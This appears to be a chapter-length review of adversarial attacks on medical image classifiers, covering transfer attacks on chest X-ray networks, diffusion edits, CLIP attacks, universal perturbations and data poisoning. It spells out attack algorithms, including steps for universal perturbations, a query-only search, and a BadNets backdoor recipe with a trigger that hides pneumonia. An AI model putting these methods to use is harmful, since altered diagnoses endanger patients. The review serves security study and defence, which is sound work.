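In *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018) compared ten attacks on two large networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large. They trained both from scratch to separate ChestX-ray14 images with any disease label from those with none. The networks correctly classified 70% to 73% of 200 unaltered test images.

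Five of the attacks used the gradient: FGSM, PGD, BIM, and two methods that search for a very small perturbation, DeepFool and L-BFGS. Two used only the output probabilities. Local search looks for the most sensitive pixels, and the other attack changes a single pixel. The remaining three degraded the image by blurring it, lowering its contrast or adding random noise until the prediction changed.

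The gradient attacks cut white-box accuracy to between 0% and 1%, and people found their changes hard to see. Blurring cut it to between 3% and 6%, but the blur was obvious and can also erase real signs of disease. Accuracy was 10% to 41% after lowering the contrast, 14% to 48% after adding random noise, and 32% to 72% after local search. These changes were also mostly easy to see.

The single-pixel attack failed on every image. Taghanaki and colleagues suggest that it works on colour images but not on grey ones. The failure may have more to do with changing only one pixel than with the lack of colour. In the earlier linear classifier example, turning one pixel from black to white would move the score by only 0.01, compared with 3.5 for the attack on every pixel.

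Gradient attacks computed on one network and tested on the other left accuracy at 43% to 59%, while always answering "no disease" would have scored 53.5%. This is a much weaker result than Finlayson and colleagues obtained with a substitute. One possible reason is that the two networks had different architectures and no pretraining in common. Another is that the attack software stopped at the smallest perturbation that changed the first network's answer. That network's confidence in the wrong answer was then only about 50% to 55%, and an image that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may not cross another's.

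Accuracy under the transferred attacks was 5 to 9 percentage points higher with average pooling, which averages the signals in each small region, than with max pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal. This difference could be due to chance, because with 200 test images each accuracy has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

### What an attacker without the model must guess

To train a good substitute, an attacker has to guess the target's architecture, its initial weights, and the images its developers used for training. Finlayson and colleagues thought the first two would be easy to guess, because developers relied on the same few ImageNet networks and were likely to publish the architecture for peer review and approval.

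An attacker may not need medical images either. According to *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, an attacker can use everyday photographs instead to compute a universal perturbation for a network built by transfer learning.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured how much each correct guess about the target helps an attacker. They used fundus photographs, ChestX-ray14 and microscope images of lymph node tissue, which the classifier checks for breast cancer that has spread. For each, they trained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 networks, some from ImageNet weights and some from scratch. They split the training images in half by patient, so that the substitute could learn from the same images as the target or from different images of the same kind.

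They used FGSM and PGD without letting the attacker query the target model. After trying six budgets, they chose ε = 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels, because it was the largest at which the changes still looked subtle in all three kinds of image, although they were already visible on X-rays. The same pixel changes shuffled into random positions lowered the AUC by at most 0.01, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes rather than their size.

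The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over the two attacks and the two architectures. When the target was trained from scratch, the substitute was too.

| Target | What the substitute shares with it | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained | Pretraining, architecture, images | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained | Pretraining, images | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
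| Pretrained | Architecture, images | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| From scratch | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| From scratch | Architecture, images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| From scratch | Architecture | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| From scratch | Images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| From scratch | Neither | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

For fundus photographs, pretraining made the biggest difference. Attacks computed on a pretrained substitute reduced a pretrained target's AUC to zero when the architectures matched and to 0.24 when they differed. Attacks from a substitute with the same architecture, trained from scratch on the same images, left the AUC at 0.80. The effect was smaller for chest X-rays and was reversed for lymph nodes, where networks trained from scratch were more vulnerable to each other's attacks than pretrained networks were.

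Bortsova and colleagues noticed that this order matches how much pretraining improved the classifiers, which was 0.08 for fundus photographs, 0.03 for X-rays and nothing for lymph nodes. They suggest that networks which retain more from ImageNet pretraining have similar boundaries between classes, so an image that crosses one network's boundary tends to cross the other's. This explanation is plausible, although the pattern comes from only three datasets.

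Training the substitute on different images also weakened the attack. With the same architecture, using the other half of the data raised the AUC under attack by 0.08 to 0.26. According to Bortsova and colleagues, all earlier black-box studies of medical images, including the two described above, had assumed that the attacker had the same training images as the developer. The transfer results of Finlayson and colleagues are therefore close to the best that an attacker without the model could have achieved in 2018.

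To test whether a hospital would be safer training on its own private images, Bortsova and colleagues trained target networks on a tenth of one half of the data, about 4,000 fundus photographs or X-rays, and substitute networks on the whole of the other half. When both networks were pretrained and had the same architecture, the attack cut the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13 on fundus photographs, but only from 0.69 to 0.58 on X-rays. The attack barely changed the AUC of targets trained from scratch, but on fundus photographs that AUC was only 0.61 before any attack, too low to be useful.

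They recommend that developers keep the design of a clinical system confidential and avoid standard parts where this doesn't reduce performance much. But for fundus photographs, giving up pretraining lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.86, and this loss would affect every patient even if no one attacked the system.

They also conclude that clinical systems may not be very easy to attack without access to the model, because the changes to the images became visible before the attacks reached their full effect. This qualifies the findings of Ma and colleagues, whose white-box attacks needed only tiny perturbations.

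A classifier like the one in the *Cell* paper would probably be an easy target, although Bortsova and colleagues did not test OCT scans. The images and the frozen Inception v3 layers are public, so an attacker could copy both exactly and would have to imitate only the final stage.

### Edits made with a diffusion model

Since then, researchers have developed attacks that do not limit how much each pixel can change. In August 2026, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* presented one that uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, guided by a text prompt, so it can redraw an existing image with small differences.

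The attack first compresses the X-ray into a smaller array of numbers, z₀, and mixes it with random noise n:

zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · n

The constant αₜ sets how much of the original remains. The generator then estimates the noise as n̂, using the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", in which t is an invented word. It removes the estimated noise to recover the array:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · n̂) / √αₜ

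If the estimate n̂ were perfect, ẑ₀ would equal z₀ and the decoded X-ray would match the original, apart from compression losses. The prompt shifts the estimate slightly, and the attack exploits this shift. It decodes ẑ₀ into an image, passes the image to the classifier and backpropagates the gradient through the generator to the part that processes the prompt. It adjusts only that part until the classifier's prediction changes. If several images succeed, the attack keeps the one closest to the original.

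The attack lowered the AUC of classifiers for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from 0.793 to 0.389 for a DenseNet, from 0.756 to 0.565 for a ResNet and from 0.678 to 0.403 for an EfficientNet. It lowered the AUC of classifiers for many diseases at once from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. It reduced the AUC more than FGSM, PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack in every comparison, and its images stayed closer to the originals. Their structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.91, compared with 0.81 for PGD.

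This comparison is weak evidence that the diffusion attack is stronger, because the PGD attack was probably badly tuned. It lowered the ResNet's AUC for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas Finlayson and colleagues and Taghanaki and colleagues both reduced AUC to zero with white-box PGD.

The results also lack a control like the shuffled noise of Bortsova and colleagues. Passing an X-ray through a generator trained on general images may lower accuracy by itself, and a test with an unadjusted prompt would have shown by how much. The attack needs the classifier's gradient, and it is still unknown whether its images transfer to other models.

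A more basic problem is that the edited X-ray may no longer show the same disease. When an attack can change each pixel only slightly, it is reasonable to assume that the disease still shows. But a generator can redraw a faint shadow or smooth it away, and this one works from a prompt about pathology.

The study therefore asked a clinician to read the edited images. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis task, but for only 73.8% in the task with many diseases. About a quarter of the images in the second task may not be adversarial examples, because the edits may have changed the diagnosis.

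That share could be too high or too low. A clinician who reads the same X-ray twice doesn't always give the same answer, so some of the changed readings may be ordinary inconsistency. One clinician may also overlook a change that others would notice. The paper calls for several radiologists and a measure of how well they agree. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for judging such edits with human annotators, used 50 annotations for each of three diffusion-based attacks. A medical version would need readers who can make the diagnosis, which would cost much more.

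Other generative attacks raise the same problem. The earlier Concept-based Report Perturbation Attack, for example, alters clinical concepts in a radiologist's report and generates an image to match. If the altered concept is a sign of disease, the correct diagnosis for the new image may also change.

### Classifiers built from image-text models

Many newer medical classifiers are based on CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions. It has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training makes the lists similar for an image and its caption. To classify an X-ray, the developer writes a description of each possible diagnosis, and the model picks the one whose list is most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task.

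Such a model has gradients like any other, so PGD works on it. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the original CLIP on 15 image collections, including the lymph node images that Bortsova and colleagues had used. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most one grey level, CLIP's accuracy on the lymph node images was 0.08%. The best version they trained on adversarial examples reached 37.8%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

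They also tested a medical CLIP on chest X-rays, but only after such training. With their best method, PGD lowered the AUC from 0.876 to 0.724 on the CheXpert collection and from 0.730 to 0.571 on ChestX-ray14. The test included no undefended model, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, attacked four medical CLIP models by imitating changes that happen to images in a hospital. The attack can shade a scan unevenly, as a scanner might, change the display brightness and contrast, and shrink and compress the file. A search program tries many settings, using only the model's outputs and no gradients, and keeps the version that most favours the wrong answer. If that version differs too much from the original, the program blends the two until their SSIM reaches a set minimum.

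Each model was tested on 100 diseased and 100 healthy images of each kind. When attacked images had to keep a structural similarity (SSIM) of at least 0.8 to the originals, accuracy on chest X-rays fell from 85.5% to 28.0% for Rad-CLIP and from 64.0% to 24.5% for BioMed-CLIP. Rad-CLIP's accuracy on brain MRI scans fell from 93.0% to 50.5%. The other two models scored only 58.5% and 50.5% on unaltered X-rays, so their losses under attack are weak evidence of how a usable classifier would be affected.

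For Rad-CLIP on X-rays, changing the display settings alone lowered accuracy to 40.0%. Shrinking and compression alone lowered it to 52.0%, and shading alone to 68.0%. Chen and colleagues emphasise that combinations of steps did more damage than any single step. This is partly a result of the method, because the full attack tries both single steps and combinations and keeps the worst result for each image.

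The figures also don't measure how often ordinary processing would cause such errors, because the program searched for the most harmful settings. An SSIM of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that a faint lesion stays visible after compression, so these images need the same check by clinicians as the diffusion edits.

Other attacks target models that write out a diagnosis in words. *When Background Matters* (2026) presents a black-box attack that transfers between such models and makes them give a wrong but clinically plausible diagnosis. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues tested it on six kinds of medical image. They argue that earlier transferable attacks, developed on everyday photographs, leave distortions a clinician would easily notice, and designed theirs to avoid this.

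## One perturbation that works on most images

An attacker who uses PGD has to compute a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single pattern can often do the work of all of them. They defined a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) as a pattern δ that meets two conditions:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and P[C(x + δ) ≠ C(x)] ≥ r

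Here C(x) is the class the classifier predicts for image x, and r is the fooling rate the attacker wants over images picked at random. The team tested six networks on everyday photographs, changing each pixel by at most ten grey levels. Fooling rates were 78% to 94% on photographs not used to compute the pattern.

### Building the pattern

The algorithm goes through a set of images and adds a small step to the pattern whenever it reaches an image that the pattern doesn't yet mislead. In the original version, each step was roughly the smallest change that would take the image across the classifier's decision boundary. Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, used FGSM instead, which also lets the attacker choose a target class. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting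 COVID-19 cases*, give the steps for an L∞ budget:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Pick a random image x. If the classifier's answer for x + δ already differs from its answer for x, go on to another image.
3. Otherwise, compute an FGSM step at the perturbed image: s = α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, C(x))).
4. If adding s changes the classifier's answer, update the pattern to Π(δ + s), where Π is the same projection as in PGD. If the answer stays the same, discard s.
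5. Repeat until every image has had its turn, then start another pass, up to a set number of passes.

For an L2 budget, the attacker uses the gradient itself, scaled to length α, instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole pattern evenly. In a targeted attack, the step lowers the loss for the target class, and the attacker keeps the step only if the classifier then predicts that class.

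Steps computed for different images may not reinforce one another. With a linear classifier they must, because the gradient points the same way for every image of a class. In the earlier worked example, the pattern that raised one healthy patient's score by 3.5 would raise every other patient's score by the same amount. But a single pattern can push scores in only one direction, so if half the patients are healthy and a linear classifier classifies every patient correctly, no single pattern can change more than half of its predictions.

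In a deep network, the most damaging direction differs from image to image, but these directions are related. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a minimal perturbation for each of many photographs and found strong correlations between them, which suggests that most lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. A random pattern built from the 100 main directions changed the network's prediction for 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for an ordinary random pattern of the same size and 85% for the UAP. The researchers think these shared directions partly explain why universal perturbations exist.

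### What the attacker saves

Once the pattern exists, attacking another image takes one addition per pixel. The attacker no longer needs the model and doesn't have to know what the image shows. With PGD, they would have to intercept each image and run the model on it many times before the hospital's classifier processed it. The pattern can also be computed from few images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used only 500, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the resulting pattern misled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photographs.

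A pattern meant for all images gives up some strength because it can't exploit the details of any one of them. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared three levels of generality on microscope images of bowel tissue. Perturbations computed for individual images cut accuracy on those images from 97% to 0%, but left it at 95% on other images. Patterns computed for a single class of tissue cut accuracy on new images of that class to 30%. A universal pattern cut accuracy to 12% on new images of all nine classes. On the images used to compute it, the universal pattern was slightly less effective than the individual perturbations.

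### Seven classifiers on the OCT scans and X-rays

In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) tested such patterns on version 3 of the Kermany images and on photographs of skin lesions. They randomly selected equal numbers of images from each class, which gave 7,840 OCT scans for training and 3,360 for testing, and 1,800 X-rays for training and 540 for testing. They don't mention splitting the images by patient, so some patients' scans are probably in both the training and test sets.

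The team fine-tuned all layers of seven ImageNet networks at 299 × 299 pixels. Average clean accuracy was 95.8% on the OCT scans and 98.4% on the X-rays. They then computed UAPs in up to 15 passes over the training images and measured the fooling rate on the test images. They limited the size of each UAP to 6% of the average image size for OCT scans and 4% for X-rays, using the same norm to measure both the UAP and the images.

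| Classifier | OCT, L2 | OCT, L∞ | X-ray, L2 | X-ray, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 70.2% | 73.9% | 81.7% | 79.8% |
| VGG16 | 72.4% | 74.9% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| VGG19 | 72.8% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.2% | 74.8% | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 69.6% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 68.8% | 73.0% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-169 | 50.3% | 72.3% | 67.6% | 71.3% |

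Random patterns of the same size changed at most 5.4% of the predictions on OCT scans and 7.4% on X-rays, so the perturbation's effect came from its direction.

If an attack makes an accurate classifier give every image the same answer, the fooling rate is only 75% with four classes of equal size and 50% with two. Most of the OCT results are just below 75%, and the classifiers had almost collapsed to a single answer. Under the L2 attack, Inception v3 called most scans CNV (abnormal vessels under the retina), and ResNet-50 called most of them DME (swelling of the macula). Both diagnoses lead to an urgent referral, so this attack would mostly cause a large number of false alarms. It would also be easy to notice if an attacker used it on every patient.

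Under the L2 attack on X-rays, both VGG networks assigned most images to a single class, which was pneumonia for VGG16 and normal for VGG19. Hirano and colleagues describe these networks as relatively robust because their fooling rates were lower, and suggest that shallower networks may resist attacks better. But a classifier that gives every child the same diagnosis is useless, and its fooling rate is 50% only because there are two classes.

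The other five networks had fooling rates of 68% to 82% on X-rays, which collapse can't explain. Even if the L2 attack on Inception v3 changed the prediction for every image in one class, it must also have changed the prediction for at least 63% of images in the other. The same pattern therefore caused the network to classify healthy lungs as diseased and diseased lungs as healthy. No single pattern could do this to a linear classifier, so the pattern's effect on the network must have depended on the image it was added to.

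The survey *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* reports that the study found success rates above 80% for both targeted and untargeted attacks. For untargeted attacks on X-rays, only one network under one norm exceeded 80%. The survey also omits the number of classes, which readers need to see that a 50% success rate may mean the classifier has failed completely.

### False alarms and hidden disease

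Hirano and colleagues also computed targeted UAPs, which are designed to make a classifier give a diagnosis the attacker chooses. They used an L2 budget of 6% for OCT scans and 2% for X-rays. The table shows the share of all test images that each classifier assigned to the target class. With no attack, this share would be about 25% for OCT scans and 50% for X-rays.

| Classifier | OCT to normal | OCT to CNV | X-ray to normal | X-ray to pneumonia |
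|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 84.1% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG16 | 32.4% | 97.7% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| VGG19 | 41.2% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.9% | 98.5% | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 84.5% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 41.8% | 88.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| DenseNet-169 | 41.7% | 92.7% | 95.7% | 93.1% |

The attack worked on every network when the aim was to have OCT scans classified as CNV, but it worked well on only three when the aim was to have them classified as normal. Scans that were already normal inflate the success rate for the second aim. With those scans excluded, the attack made Inception v3 classify about 79% of the diseased scans as normal, but made VGG16 do so for only about 10%.

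On X-rays, the targeted attack worked in both directions on all seven networks. At least nine in ten of the children with pneumonia would have received a "normal" result, with the perturbation limited to half the size allowed in the untargeted attack. This is the most worrying result in the study, because a missed pneumonia does more harm than a false alarm and a single normal result would not look suspicious.

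### How large the perturbations are

Budgets of 4% and 6% are larger than they sound because, under the L∞ norm, they are percentages of the image's brightest pixel value, which averaged 253 in both collections. They allowed changes of up to about 10 grey levels per pixel in X-rays and 15 in OCT scans. Bortsova and colleagues, who attacked images one at a time, used about two and a half levels and could see the changes on X-rays even then.

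The L2 budgets were smaller. The average L2 norm was 40,738 for an X-ray and 15,077 for an OCT scan, which is much darker. Spread evenly over 89,401 pixels, the untargeted budgets are about 5.5 grey levels per pixel for X-rays and 3 for OCT scans, and the targeted budget for X-rays is 2.7. The L2 perturbations were smaller for OCT scans than for X-rays, although Hirano and colleagues report that OCT scans needed slightly larger perturbations, which is true of the percentages.

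The team calls the altered images "almost imperceptible" and supports this with examples, but reports no test with clinicians. A radiologist might well notice the L∞ patterns on X-rays, given what Bortsova and colleagues saw at a lower budget. But visibility also depends on a pattern's texture, so the number of grey levels alone isn't enough to tell.

### Retraining the classifier on the patterns

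Hirano and colleagues also tried a simple form of adversarial training as a defence. They computed ten UAPs against Inception v3, added one of the ten to each image in a random half of the training set, and trained the network for five more epochs (passes through the training images). Then they computed a new UAP against the retrained network and measured its success. They repeated this cycle five times.

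| Images | Untargeted fooling rate before | After five cycles |
|---|---|---|
| OCT | 70.2% | 13.1% |
| X-ray | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Skin | 92.2% | 82.1% |

The defence did not reduce accuracy on clean images. It clearly helped on OCT scans, but the network still misclassified about 40% of the normal scans, mostly as DME. Normal scans make up a quarter of the test set, so they account for about 10 of the remaining 13 percentage points of error.

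The improvement on X-rays mostly doesn't reflect better diagnosis under attack. When attacked, the original network got most images wrong in both classes, while the retrained network called most images normal. This gives a fooling rate near 50% but would leave most children with pneumonia undiagnosed. On skin lesions, the most common wrong answer changed from one round of retraining to the next, perhaps because each round blocked one way of fooling the network but not others.

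Retraining worked better against UAPs designed to make the classifier predict CNV or pneumonia. Their success rates fell from about 95% to the levels expected without an attack, 25% on OCT scans and 50% on X-rays. On skin lesion images, the success rate of the UAP targeting melanoma fell from about 95% to 30%, still well above the 10% expected without an attack.

The team computed a new pattern against each retrained network, which avoided the mistake of testing a defence only on perturbations it had already seen. But they used the same algorithm each time and did not report how the retrained networks performed against single-image attacks such as PGD. The 13.1% on OCT scans therefore applies only to this kind of attack.

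The same kind of retraining had given only limited protection on everyday photographs, which is another reason for caution. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used it on an ImageNet network, the fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. A second round raised the rate to 80.0%, and further rounds did not improve on the first.

### Patterns that do not transfer

An attacker without access to the model could try computing a UAP on a substitute model. This worked fairly well among ImageNet networks. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, UAPs computed for one architecture had fooling rates of 39% to 74% on the others.

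The L2 pattern that Hirano and colleagues computed for Inception v3 hardly worked on other networks for the Kermany images. It changed about 2% of those networks' predictions on OCT scans and about 10% on X-rays, and random patterns did almost as well. On skin lesions the figure was about 45%. Targeted patterns did no better than the baseline on the other networks for any of the three kinds of image.

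The team suggests that transfer may need colour images and many classes. The skin lesion images fit this explanation, since they are in colour and have seven classes. But Bortsova and colleagues found that single-image attacks on chest X-rays, which are grey, did transfer between pretrained networks with different architectures. Their classifiers were much less accurate than those trained on the Kermany X-rays, so many of their images may have been close to a decision boundary and easy to push across it. The team's result means that guessing the right architecture matters a great deal to an attacker, at least for universal patterns on these images.

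### Patterns from everyday photographs

In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) tested whether a hospital gains some protection by keeping its training images private. They attacked the same classifiers but gave the algorithm 100,000 photographs instead of medical images, converted to greyscale for the OCT and X-ray networks. The attacker still needed the network's weights to compute gradients.

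These patterns, computed from photographs, had a fooling rate of about 50% on X-rays for all three networks with an L2 budget of 4%. On OCT scans, with an L∞ budget of 8%, or about 20 grey levels, the rate was 40% to 60% for Inception v3 and 60% to 70% for ResNet-50 and VGG16. Patterns computed from medical images had higher fooling rates.

The perturbation made the X-ray networks classify most images as "normal". Minagi and colleagues attribute this to the everyday photographs used to create the perturbation, about 80% of which the networks classified as "pneumonia". The algorithm is designed to change as many classifications as possible, so it produced a pattern that pushes images away from "pneumonia", and that pattern also worked on real X-rays. An attacker could presumably influence the result by choosing different photographs.

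Patterns made from photographs could often push the networks towards a chosen class. Those aimed at "normal" made the networks give that label to 94% to 100% of X-rays and 92% to 100% of OCT scans. Patterns aimed at pneumonia succeeded on only 60% to 80% of X-rays, and about half of the X-rays already had that label. Patterns aimed at CNV succeeded on 96% to 99% of scans for Inception v3 and VGG16, but on only 36% to 48% for ResNet-50.

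Minagi and colleagues suspected that transfer learning was the cause, since a fine-tuned network keeps much of what it learned from photographs. So they trained Inception v3 from scratch, for 300 epochs instead of 50. Its clean accuracy was 95.3% on OCT scans and 97.8% on X-rays, almost the same as with pretraining.

They attacked these networks with twice the budget. On X-rays, the pattern from photographs now had a fooling rate of only 22%, while the pattern from medical images reached 46%. On OCT scans, both reached about 75%. However, the budget under the L∞ norm was 16%, or about 40 grey levels, which is more than Curl and colleagues class as clearly visible.

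Training from scratch seems to have made the X-ray classifier harder to attack without reducing its accuracy, whereas Bortsova and colleagues saw a clear loss of accuracy on fundus photographs. The experiment covers one architecture and a small test set, and training from scratch took six times as many epochs. But the result suggests that developers working with similar images could test whether they need pretraining.

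### Patterns found by queries alone

Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, removed the need for the network's weights. Their attacker can submit images and see the probability of each class, and searches for a pattern by trial and error:

1. Start with no perturbation and choose a random smooth wave pattern.
2. Add a small amount of it to the current perturbation, and project the result back to the size limit.
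3. Submit all the attacker's images with this perturbation. If the classifier's total confidence in its original answers falls, keep the change.
4. If it does not fall, try subtracting the wave pattern instead.
5. Repeat with another wave pattern, up to 5,000 times.

For a targeted attack, the attacker keeps changes that raise the total confidence in the target class. Koga and Takemoto searched for patterns using 800 OCT scans or 200 X-rays, then tested the patterns on the remaining test images. The table shows fooling rates and targeted success rates, with an L∞ budget of 8% for OCT scans and an L2 budget of 4% for X-rays.

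| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCT, untargeted | 44.9% | 69.3% | 75.1% |
| OCT to CNV | 92.2% | 93.5% | 97.9% |
| OCT to normal | 27.3% | 28.6% | 25.1% |
| X-ray, untargeted | 41.8% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| X-ray to pneumonia | 91.8% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| X-ray to normal | 67.1% | 53.8% | 97.4% |

The attacker could almost always create false alarms but could rarely hide disease. On OCT scans, perturbations designed to produce a "normal" label did no better than random ones. On X-rays, they worked well only against VGG16. The untargeted X-ray attack also caused most images to be labelled "pneumonia".

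Koga and Takemoto suggest that the failure may be due to the attacker's limited information and to imbalance between the classes. Imbalance may explain a similar failure on skin lesions, but the OCT and X-ray sets were balanced. It may also be easier for smooth waves to imitate a sign of disease than to cancel one. Patterns computed with gradients did hide disease on the same networks, so the failure comes from the search method and gives the classifiers no lasting protection.

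The attack also needs 4 to 8 million queries for the OCT scans and 1 to 2 million for the X-rays, because each of its 5,000 rounds submits every image once or twice. Koga and Takemoto argue that this matters little, since the attacker searches once and can then reuse the pattern indefinitely. But according to NIST, recent single-image attacks need fewer than 1,000 queries each, so an attacker would have to alter thousands of OCT scans before the universal pattern saved any queries. A service that limited or monitored queries would also have a good chance of stopping the search.

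### COVID-19 classifiers

COVID-Net is an open-source family of networks that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. Anyone can download its weights, so a white-box attack is realistic. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto attacked two versions, which had accuracies of 92.6% and 94.4% on clean images. They used perturbation budgets of only 1% and 2%, or about 2.4 and 4.7 grey levels under the L∞ norm.

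With the 2% budget, the networks got 86% to 87% of the test images wrong, including images they had misclassified before the attack. This again reflects a collapse to a single answer. Only 31 of the 231 test images showed COVID-19, so a network that always answered "COVID-19" would be wrong on 86.6% of them. With the 1% budget, the error rate was 58% to 81%.

Targeted patterns at 2% succeeded on 94% to 100% of the images, whichever class was the target. At 1%, the smaller network still recognised nearly all the COVID-19 images, although it mistook about half the normal images for pneumonia and vice versa.

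It took much smaller perturbations to fool COVID-Net than to fool the classifiers trained on the Kermany images. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto suspect that the reason is its training data, which contained only 152 COVID-19 images among 13,569. The developers gave those images extra weight during training, which may have made the network more prone to predict COVID-19. Because the images came from several public collections, the network may also have relied on differences in age or hospital, which a perturbation might easily disguise.

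Five cycles of retraining lowered the smaller network's error rate under a new 2% pattern from 87.4% to 22.1%. As with the OCT scans, most of the remaining errors were in one class, here the patients with other kinds of pneumonia. The network still misdiagnosed 45% of them.

### A later test on pathology models

All four of these medical studies list Takemoto as an author, and two reused the classifiers from the 2021 study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent replication would be. Wang and colleagues, a different team, have since tested universal patterns on much newer models, though on microscope images of tissue.

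One team attacked seven foundation models for pathology, which are large networks that learn general visual features from huge numbers of tissue images. Developers build many classifiers on top of them. The team looked for a pattern that made a model's features for the altered image as different as possible from those for the original, rather than targeting one classifier's answers. Finding the pattern took about 13 minutes on a single graphics card and used 900 images. The pattern could change each pixel by at most 20 grey levels.

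Unlike the patterns of Hirano and colleagues, this one transferred to other models. The team computed it on UNI2-h, where it cut accuracy to 12%, about the same as guessing among the nine tissue types. On two models not used to compute it, accuracy fell from 97% to 26% and from 96% to 49%. Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect. On tumour images from another collection, the pattern lowered accuracy by about 20%.

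Part of this success came from randomly masking the pattern and ignoring some of the model's internal connections while computing the gradient. This made the pattern weaker against UNI2-h but stronger against other models, because it could no longer rely on the quirks of one network. All seven models are also vision transformers, whereas Hirano and colleagues moved patterns between quite different architectures. The budget was also larger, and the images were in colour.

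Wang and colleagues did not separate these possible causes, so we can't conclude from their result that universal patterns would now transfer between OCT or X-ray classifiers. The result does show that the weak transfer found in 2021 is not a general rule. A foundation model also makes a universal pattern more useful to an attacker, because one computed for the shared model may work against every classifier built on it.

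## Poisoned training data and backdoors

The attacks described so far alter the images given to a trained classifier. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, and the developer unknowingly trains a faulty classifier on it. The damage shows only when a hospital uses the classifier on patients, perhaps years after the attacker last had access to the data.

The changes an attacker can make depend on their role. Someone who contributes images can add altered ones, someone who can edit only the labels can falsify them, and someone who publishes a pretrained model can corrupt it before anyone downloads it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) points out that radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators already contribute data in their jobs, so they would not have to break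 into any system to poison it.

Training lowers a network's loss on the examples the developer supplies, including any with false labels. If every mislabelled image carries the same small mark, the network can lower its loss on those images most easily by responding to the mark. It also learns the real signs of disease, because it still has to use them to classify all the other images.

### Planting a backdoor

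A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen answer when a particular mark, the trigger, appears in the image. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, planted one in classifiers for PneumoniaMNIST, the 28 × 28 copy of the Kermany X-rays. He followed a standard recipe called BadNets:

1. Choose a trigger and a target class. Tamang chose a white square of 3 × 3 pixels near the bottom right corner and the class "normal".
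2. Take some training images from the other class, here pneumonia, and paste the trigger into each one.
3. Change the labels of those images to the target class.
4. Let training run as usual on the mixture of clean and poisoned images.

The pasting step computes x′ = x · (1 − m) + r · m, where x is the original image, r is the trigger and m is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can later use the backdoor by pasting the same square into a patient's X-ray, without computing gradients or querying the model.

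Researchers judge a backdoor by its clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy has to stay close to that of an unpoisoned classifier, or the developer will notice that something is wrong. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the target class. Tamang calculated this rate using only images from other classes. The table shows averages over five training runs.

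| Share of training images poisoned | Number of images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.9% | 86.6% |
| 1% | about 47 | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| 5% | about 235 | 99.9% | 86.2% |
| 10% | about 471 | 100% | 75.6% |

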